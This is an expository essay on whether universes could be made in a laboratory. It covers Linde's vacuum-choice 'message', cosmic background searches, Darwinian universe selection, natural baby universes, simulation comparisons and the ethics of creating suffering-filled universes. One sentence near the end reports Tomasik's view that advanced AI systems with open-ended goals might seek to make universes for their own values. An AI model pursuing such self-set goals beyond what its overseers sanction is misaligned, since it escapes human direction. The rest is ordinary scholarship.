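Linde next asks why anyone would make a universe. The makers could not draw energy from it, because energy is conserved. They could not enter it, because it is microscopic and extremely dense at first and then separates from their own. They could not leave a written message either, because inflation would stretch the writing so far that the inhabitants would live for billions of years "in a corner of one letter" and see only featureless space.

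Linde found one exception in the laws of physics, which inflation cannot dilute because they hold everywhere. Many theories allow several vacuum states, each with its own particle masses and forces. By choosing the right temperature, pressure and external fields, the makers of a universe might start it in a particular vacuum and so choose its laws.

The length of such a message depends on how many vacua exist. String theorists often quote 10^500, and choosing one of them conveys about 1,660 bits, enough for about 200 characters of text. Linde adds that a universe with simple laws would carry little information. In ours, the proton is about 2,000 times as heavy as the electron, and other particle masses have equally odd ratios. He wonders whether this is why physicists find the laws so hard to understand, and whether our universe is the work of "a physicist hacker".

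Linde's question is playful, and he does not present it as a finding, though he told Merali, "I am not so sure that this is just a joke." His calculation does not bear on whether our universe had a maker, and one would also expect odd ratios between masses if nobody chose them.

### Whether the chosen laws would survive

Linde's argument raises a problem for the hacker, whose message lies in the choice of vacuum. If inflation starts at a high enough energy, it becomes eternal and produces regions in every possible vacuum, so the hacker's choice is lost among the others. The message survives only if inflation starts at low energy, but creation is most likely near the Planck scale.

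Linde's formulas show how severe the conflict is. During each interval 1/H, the field jumps at random by about H/2π and rolls downhill by about M_p²/(2πφ). Inflation is eternal when the jumps are larger than the roll, which for this potential happens when φ exceeds about 0.9λ^(−1/6)M_p. A universe as large as ours requires a starting value of about 4M_p, which is below this threshold only if λ is no more than about 10^-4. At that λ, the probability of creating the universe in a laboratory is at best e^(−10,000), a decimal point followed by more than 4,000 zeros. With λ near 1, the makers have a fair chance of success but no control over the result.

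These figures assume that a single field drives inflation throughout. A strongly coupled field could start the universe and a weakly coupled one could drive the later inflation, but the universe would still start near the Planck density, where the scrambling happens.

*Can the Universe Create Itself?* adds an objection that also applies at lower energies. Even if the makers could push a region into some false vacuum, it would then inflate and decay into an infinite number of bubbles. Each bubble can end up in a different true vacuum, and it is hard to see how anyone could control which vacuum each one reaches. Linde's low-energy message therefore also requires the makers to choose a vacuum that leads to only one set of laws.

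### A message in the background radiation

In *Message in the Sky* (2005), Hsu and Zee looked for a place that could hold a longer message. They chose the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, because every advanced civilisation can observe it. Its temperature varies across the sky by about one part in 100,000. Cosmologists describe this variation with a list of numbers, C_l, which give its strength at angles of about 180°/l.

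Inflation produces these variations, and their strength depends on the shape of the field's potential. Hsu and Zee imagined a creator who adds small bumps and dips to the potential, so that successive C_l are above, below or exactly at the expected value. The three levels would encode the mathematical symmetries behind the forces of nature. Hsu and Zee estimated that such a message could contain at most 10^5 bits. They argued that a physical constant could hold only a shorter message, because nobody could measure one to that many digits.

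Hsu and Zee's message avoids the erasure Linde described, because it is again a physical law and inflation copies it everywhere. But their creator must adjust the fundamental equations, which is more than Linde's makers do when they choose among vacua that their physics already provides. A laboratory could send this kind of message only if some available vacuum happened to have a potential of the right shape.

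The capacity is also much smaller than Hsu and Zee thought. Within weeks, Scott and Zibin replied in *The Real Message in the Sky* that neighbouring C_l are blurred together, so nobody can set each one separately. They cut the estimate to about 300 bits and added that most of the detail in the pattern differs from one distant observer to another. Hsu and Zee questioned the assumptions behind the lower figure, but noted that 300 bits would still be enough for a short version of their message.

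Hippke (2020), in *Searching for a message in the angular power spectrum of the cosmic microwave background*, carried out the search. He compared measurements from the Planck and WMAP satellites with the standard prediction, and wrote 1 for each value above it and 0 for each below. The first 500 digits contain 254 of one kind and 246 of the other. They match neither π nor the other famous constants he tried, and they pass standard tests for randomness.

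The search rules out little more than a simple repeated pattern. The digits of π would pass the same tests. The readings from the two satellites also differ in 18 per cent of the first 500 digits, so even a real message would contain many errors.

### Universes selected for their makers

A maker could leave a trace without intending a message, if making universes changed which laws are common. The physicist Lee Smolin proposed that black holes give birth to universes whose laws differ slightly from the parent's, so laws that produce many black holes become more common. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Louis Crane was the first to add intelligent life to this scheme. In 1995, Edward Harrison combined Smolin's idea with Farhi and Guth's work on laboratory universes. He proposed that intelligent beings make universes suited to life, life there makes more, and universes without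 life leave no descendants. This would explain why the constants of nature suit us. *Life, Intelligence and Multiverse* (2016) objects that intelligent beings need not choose to make universes.

The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb revived the idea in *Was Our Universe Created in a Laboratory?* (Scientific American, 2021). He ranks civilisations by whether they can reproduce the conditions that gave rise to them. A class A civilisation can make a universe, while ours is class C, or perhaps D because we are damaging the climate. Loeb thinks our universe was selected because it produces class A civilisations, though ours need not be one of them. He also argues that the most common kind of universe would be one that only just produces a single class A civilisation.

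That last step does not fit the Darwinian argument. Universes with a thousand class A civilisations could have far more offspring than universes with one, so selection would favour them even if they were rare at first.

Selection also requires inheritance. If a child universe's laws have nothing to do with its parent's, a fertile universe is no more likely than any other to have fertile children. Loeb compares universes to organisms that pass on genetic material, but gives no mechanism. Linde's argument allows inheritance when inflation starts at low energy, since the makers could then reproduce their own vacuum. But high-energy starts are much more likely to succeed, and they rule out inheritance because eternal inflation would fill the child with regions of every kind. Selection does need small differences between parent and child. *Solitons as Key Parts to Produce a Universe in the Laboratory*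 suggests that different methods of creation might produce different forces and couplings, but nobody has shown that the differences would be small.

### Birth from a parent universe with no maker

A universe can come from another universe without anyone having made it. Linde thought it at least as reasonable for our universe to have come from another one as from nothing. He noted that in some theories a universe that formed this way would inflate only briefly and might have measurably curved space, though he did not find the model natural. Measurements since then have found no curvature.

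Cao, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Can we live in a baby universe...?*, work out a detailed example. They add a new force to known physics, along with a field that gets stuck in a false vacuum as the young parent universe cools. The field decays to its true vacuum almost everywhere, but by chance it decays late in a few regions. There, the radiation thins out while the false vacuum keeps its density, so the region begins to inflate. If it grows larger than 1/H in time, it becomes a child universe behind a black hole. Like other natural bubbles that date from a big bang, it avoids Farhi and Guth's obstacle.

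Inflation in such a child universe normally never ends, so cosmologists had assumed that we could not live in one. *Cosmological Consequences of Domain Walls Biased by Quantum Gravity* describes another natural way for child universes to form, through walls between regions with different field values, and these universes do inflate for ever. In the model of Cao and colleagues, cooling eventually makes the quarks condense. This gives the Higgs field a small value, which tips the new field out of its false vacuum. Inflation then stops, and the energy released starts a hot big bang.

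For a coupling of the new force between 0.36 and 0.39, Cao and colleagues calculate a probability above 0.999 that we live in a child universe. The figure applies only if their model is true, and they chose the timing and size of the late region to make it as large as possible. Experiments can test the model. A collider could find the particle that carries the new force and measure its coupling. If the coupling is in that range, the phase transition would have filled the parent universe with gravitational waves that the planned LISA detector would easily pick up, but the waves could not have entered the child. Finding the particle without the waves would be strong evidence, within this model, that we live in a child universe. No comparable test exists for a laboratory origin. In this model, parent and child also have the same particle physics, an inheritance that Loeb's idea lacks.

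### The comparison with a simulated world

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a different way our world might have been made. He argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that survive choose to run them, or we are almost certainly in a simulation ourselves. The third follows if the first two are false, because simulated people would then vastly outnumber unsimulated ones.

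Bostrom's argument depends on the assumption that a computer running the right program would have conscious minds in it. The laboratory hypothesis doesn't need this assumption, because a child universe is made of ordinary space and matter and its inhabitants have ordinary bodies. But it does depend on physics that nobody has tested, such as tunnelling to an inflating region. A simulator also has to power every step of the computation, whereas the maker of a child universe supplies only a few grams or kilograms of matter at the start, and inflation then enlarges the universe without further input.

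The two kinds of maker would also have different powers. Someone running a simulation could watch it, change it, or switch it off. The maker of a child universe loses sight of it behind a horizon, never learns what kind of civilisation formed there, and cannot intervene, as Loeb told Martin (2021) in *Our universe was made by aliens in a lab, theorises Harvard scientist*. The child universe doesn't depend on a computer, so it would continue even if the maker's own world ended.

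A simulator could put a message anywhere at any time. Hippke notes that a message in the background radiation might then be meant for us alone, in which case it would not matter that distant observers see a different pattern. Someone who made a universe in a laboratory could not intervene after the start. An intervention in the middle of cosmic history, if anyone ever found one, would therefore count in favour of a simulation and against a laboratory.

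## What making universes would mean for the far future

One practical reason to make a child universe would be to send a message into it. Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues (1999) ask in *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* whether a dying civilisation could pass on its knowledge this way.

Garriga and colleagues assume that no civilisation lasts for ever. Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that one might, if it thought more and more slowly as its energy ran low, but they side with later work by Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, who concluded that it is physically impossible to keep slowing down for ever. Eternal inflation keeps producing new regions with fresh stars, but no signal from our region can reach them, even at the speed of light.

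### A container at the centre of an implosion

The simplest plan is to put the message in a durable container, send it into space and wait for a bubble of new inflation to engulf it, but a black hole would almost certainly engulf it first. Our universe has a small vacuum energy, so inflating bubbles should very occasionally form in it by tunnelling. Black holes form in the same way, but more often by a factor of about exp(10^122).

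Eduardo Guendelman suggested a more active plan to Garriga and colleagues. The civilisation would make a small region of high-energy vacuum implode around the container, as in Farhi, Guth and Guven's tunnelling route. The senders would never learn whether the plan had worked.

Two formulas decide whether this could work. In Planck units, where H = 1 means inflation at the Planck scale, the chance of success P and the largest message I_max are about

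P ~ exp(−1/H²) and I_max = 1/(12H²)

The second formula follows from two limits. The container must be smaller than 1/H, or the expansion will tear it apart. It also can't hold more information than a black hole of the same size. If it did, it could collapse into a black hole and lower the total entropy, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

Slower inflation leaves room for a longer message but makes success less likely. A message of I bits requires 1/H² to be at least 12I, so the sender needs about exp(12I) attempts. Each extra bit multiplies the number of attempts by about 160,000. A typical book contains 10^7 bits, so sending one would take roughly exp(10^8) attempts. That number has more than 40 million digits, while the number of particles in the visible universe has fewer than a hundred. At the Planck scale a single attempt might succeed, but there would be room for less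 than one bit.

Garriga and colleagues seem to underestimate the capacity by a factor of about 12. They base their figure on the largest black hole that fits in an inflating space, which has a radius of 1/(√3H). A quarter of that black hole's surface area is π/(3H²), about twelve times their figure. The larger capacity doesn't rescue the plan, because a book would still take about exp(10^7) attempts.

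Garriga and colleagues conclude that every scheme based on tunnelling will fail, and that the remaining hope is to use negative energy to get round Farhi and Guth's theorem. The experimenter would need an energy density of about −H² across a distance 1/H for a time 1/H. For fields that don't interact, quantum inequalities limit the size of a negative energy density lasting a time t to about 1/t⁴, which here is H⁴. This limit reaches the required H² only when H is at least 1, which is again the Planck scale, where the container holds almost nothing.

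The inequalities that limit negative energy may not apply to interacting fields. Garriga and colleagues also point to the Casimir effect, a steady negative energy between two metal plates, which seems to exceed the limit. Alternatively, spacetime may have a maximum curvature. Every black hole would then contain a new inflating universe, and the sender would only have to drop the container into a black hole.

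Garriga and colleagues imagine that a container that arrived safely could also deliver a device that rebuilds the old civilisation, perhaps including some of its members. Because the container could hold only so much information, the senders might have to simplify those members. If each civilisation launched enough containers, the chain of descendants might never end. But such a container can carry only a finite number of different messages, so the civilisations' knowledge would eventually stop growing. Garriga and colleagues wonder whether the chain would have any point after that.

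### Whether a new universe would be good or bad

Garriga and colleagues count a mission as a success if the information reaches one civilisation that can send messages of its own. The new universe would also have a great many other inhabitants. Brian Tomasik argues in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that their suffering is reason enough not to make the universe.

If the new universe inflates eternally, it produces infinitely many further universes. Quantum chance sets the starting conditions in each, so each has some chance of containing terrible suffering. An outcome with the same nonzero chance in each of infinitely many independent trials is certain to happen infinitely often. The maker would therefore cause infinitely many acts of torture and infinitely many repetitions of the Holocaust. This conclusion depends on the role of chance, because an infinite collection need not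 contain everything, just as the infinite set of odd numbers contains no even numbers.

Infinite harm also depends on eternal inflation, so the harm might be finite in a universe that starts at a low energy. Magnus Vinding, in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, replies that even one finite universe could contain far more suffering than the whole future of the region we can reach.

Tomasik's argument is decisive for people who think that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. It is almost as strong for people who think it is wrong to create a miserable person but not wrong to fail to create a happy one. On this asymmetric view, the unhappy inhabitants count against the project, but the happy ones don't count in its favour. Tomasik also appeals to the principle that ends do not justify means. That principle fits less well, because the torture would be a foreseen side effect, not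 a means to anyone's happiness.

Classical utilitarians subtract suffering from happiness, so they need to know which would be greater. Vinding suspects suffering would be greater. Most sentient creatures may be wild animals that die soon after birth from hunger or predators, and civilisations may be too rare and short-lived to change the balance. This guess extrapolates to other worlds from the history of one planet, and it assumes that such short lives are bad on the whole.

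In *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?*, an essay for Big Think, Merali reports an argument for making universes that the Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg gave in an interview for a 2017 book. Sandberg argues that intelligent beings try to improve their surroundings, so a universe full of them should become slightly better to live in than a universe without any. He also suggests that the spread of intelligent life may have value in itself, in which case making universes might even be a duty.

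In the first point, Sandberg compares universes with intelligent life to universes without it. But someone making a universe chooses between a new universe and none, and an improving universe could still be worse than none. The case for creation therefore depends mostly on the second point, which people who prioritize preventing suffering would reject. Sandberg accepts that every rule for judging a universe has counterexamples.

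Merali also asked two physicists who work on the problem. Guendelman was untroubled, and compared the makers of a universe to parents, who know that a child's life will bring pain as well as joy. Unlike parents, though, the maker of a universe loses contact with it almost at once, and can't look after its inhabitants or help when something goes wrong. If there are enough inhabitants, the maker can also be nearly certain that some of them will have terrible lives, while parents can reasonably hope that their child will have a good one.

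Sakai told Merali that society should worry about the question in future, but that the ethics can wait because the experiment is decades away. That estimate looks optimistic, since the tunnelling route needs to reach the Planck scale, about 10^15 times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. There is time for the discussion, but it would have to come before the first serious attempt because nobody could undo a first success.

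Tomasik surveyed about 100 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and found that 37 favoured making universes and 62 did not. If they had been a random sample of the public, the true share in favour would probably lie between 28 and 47 per cent, but they were not, and Tomasik calls for further surveys. Tomasik also says that advanced AI systems with open-ended goals might want to make universes to have more of whatever they value.

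### Whether one more universe changes anything

Nature may already be making universes far faster than any laboratory could. In the 1997 book *The Inflationary Universe*, which Tomasik quotes, Guth notes that eternal inflation increases the number of universes exponentially, on timescales as short as 10^-37 seconds. A civilisation able to make a universe would need billions of years to develop, and at that rate the natural process multiplies the number of universes by about exp(3 × 10^53) in just one billion years. A laboratory universe would start its own chain of eternal inflation, but it would never catch up if it grew at the same rate. Guth leaves open whether its makers could speed it up.

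A harm still matters even if it is a tiny part of a total. Bostrom (2011) observes in *Infinite Ethics* that the Holocaust would be just as terrible if a hundred thousand other planets had suffered their own. But that reasoning applies to a finite cosmos, where each addition makes the total larger, whereas adding to an infinite total leaves it infinite.

Tomasik reports an objection from Carl Shulman, who argues that an infinite multiverse contains infinite suffering and infinite happiness whatever anyone does. Someone who made a universe could at most change the measure, roughly the share of the multiverse that each kind of thing takes up. Shulman adds that, on some accounts, new universes would leave the measure unchanged, or other actions could affect it more.

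Nobody knows which measure is right, because shares of an infinite collection depend on how one counts. Half the whole numbers are even when they are listed in the usual order. If they are listed as two odd numbers, then one even number, then two more odd ones, and so on, only a third are even, although the list still contains every whole number. Cosmologists face the same difficulty with universes. They usually count up to some cutoff and then move the cutoff further out, and different cutoffs give different answers.

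The obvious cutoff, a moment in time, leads to what Guth, in *Inflation and Eternal Inflation*, calls the youngness paradox. If the number of universes grows by a factor of e every 10^-37 seconds, universes one second younger than ours outnumber those of our age by exp(10^37) to one. We should then expect to live in one of the youngest universes that can support observers, and ours doesn't seem to be one. Guth's comparison of laboratories with nature also counts universes up to a given time, so it has the same weakness.

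Other cutoffs also have strange results. Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010) argue in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* that the most successful ones imply our galaxy will probably run into the cutoff within the next five billion years. Shulman is therefore right that the effect on the measure is unclear, and nobody can be confident that it is zero.

Tomasik answers Shulman with two analogies. Adding squares to an infinite chessboard would give exactly the same chessboard, so the addition would mean nothing. But if a bubble floats above every whole number and someone adds a second bubble above each multiple of 25, there seem to be more bubbles than before, even though mathematicians would call the two infinities equal. Tomasik thinks new universes are more like the bubbles, but would reconsider if the measure turned out to be the only real quantity. If the multiverse is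 finite, new universes clearly add to the total.

Vinding's stronger reply is to judge an act by what it adds. Suppose an act creates a universe with infinitely many sufferers. The total amount of suffering goes from zero to infinity if nothing existed before, but stays infinite if an identical universe already existed. The act and its victims are the same in both cases.

*On infinite ethics* (Carlsmith, 2022) explains that judging an act by what it adds means giving up an attractive rule. Under this rule, two worlds are equally good if their inhabitants can be paired off so that both members of each pair are equally well off. It implies that adding infinitely many sufferers to a world that already has infinitely many does not make it worse. Suppose that every fourth person in an endless line has a good life, and someone extends this to every second person. Infinitely many people gain and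 nobody loses, but under the rule the two worlds are equally good because their inhabitants can still be paired off this way. Carlsmith's impression is that most people who work on the problem would rather drop the rule than deny that this is an improvement.

The argument that new suffering doesn't matter because infinite suffering exists anyway is hard to make without the pairing rule. Shulman's other claim, that only the measure counts, doesn't depend on pairing, so it still stands. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Infinity in Ethics* lists how much difference a laboratory universe would make as an open research problem.

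### Small chances of infinite value

Even if new universes matter, the chance of making one is tiny. The subject might still outweigh everything else, on the argument that any chance of an infinite outcome has infinite expected value, but that argument does not settle whether to make universes or prevent them.

Bostrom gives the example of a universe with infinitely many lives worth +1 and infinitely many worth −1. The total is infinitely good if we add the lives in groups of two good and one bad, since each group is worth +1, but infinitely bad if we add them in groups of one good and two bad. Both groupings include every life exactly once, so the total has no definite value, and multiplying it by a probability doesn't give it one.

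Bostrom considers a rule that avoids the sum. Under this rule, we take the chance of a world with infinite good and only finite bad, subtract the chance of the reverse, and choose the act that makes the difference largest. A universe of the kind Tomasik describes has infinite amounts of both, so it adds to neither chance. Where the rule does apply, it is fanatical, because it would favour destroying a million human species to raise the chance of infinite good by far less than a trillionth.

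People usually avoid such conclusions by ignoring very small probabilities. Bostrom objects that a threshold low enough to include nuclear accidents also includes scenarios with infinite value. Vinding replies that nobody can reliably judge probabilities to the nineteenth decimal place, so we should ignore tiny differences between estimates.

The relevant probability for laboratory universes is the chance that anyone ever finds a workable method, perhaps with negative energy or at the Planck scale. That is larger than the chance that one attempt at tunnelling succeeds. Nobody can put a number on it, but it is surely greater than exp(−10^19), so a rule of ignoring tiny probabilities might not justify dismissing the subject.

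Longtermists think our actions matter mostly through their effects on the far future. Their arguments usually concern a vast but finite future, because our descendants can't travel faster than light and will eventually run out of usable energy. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, discuss creating new universes as one of several speculative ways past those limits. Work that makes humanity more likely to survive this century would also make its descendants more likely to create universes one day, and so could affect infinitely many lives.

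To compare two options, Tarsney and Wilkinson multiply the value of each possible life by the difference in its probability between the options. They add up the results and accept the sum only if it doesn't depend on the order of adding. Lives that are equally likely under both options drop out, even if there are infinitely many of them. Suppose one option raises the chance of a new universe from 50 to 51 per cent. If that universe would contain infinitely many lives, each worth +1, then each life contributes 0.01, the sum is infinite and the option is better. If infinitely many of the lives are worth +1 and infinitely many −1, the sum depends on the order, and the method doesn't rank the options.

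Tomasik's argument implies that an eternally inflating child universe would be of the mixed kind. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention that the arrangement of lives in space and time could determine the order. In an eternally inflating space, however, that would require choosing where to start and which clock to use, which brings back the measure problem.

Bostrom imagines descendants who discover how to create infinitely many people, and suggests that a decent society now would make those descendants more likely to exist and to use their discovery well. Vinding thinks that preventing new universes might be the most important cause. That priority would change if a civilisation could slow the natural production of universes, because even someone who cared only about reducing suffering might then want humanity to survive. Tomasik has never come across a proposal for slowing it.
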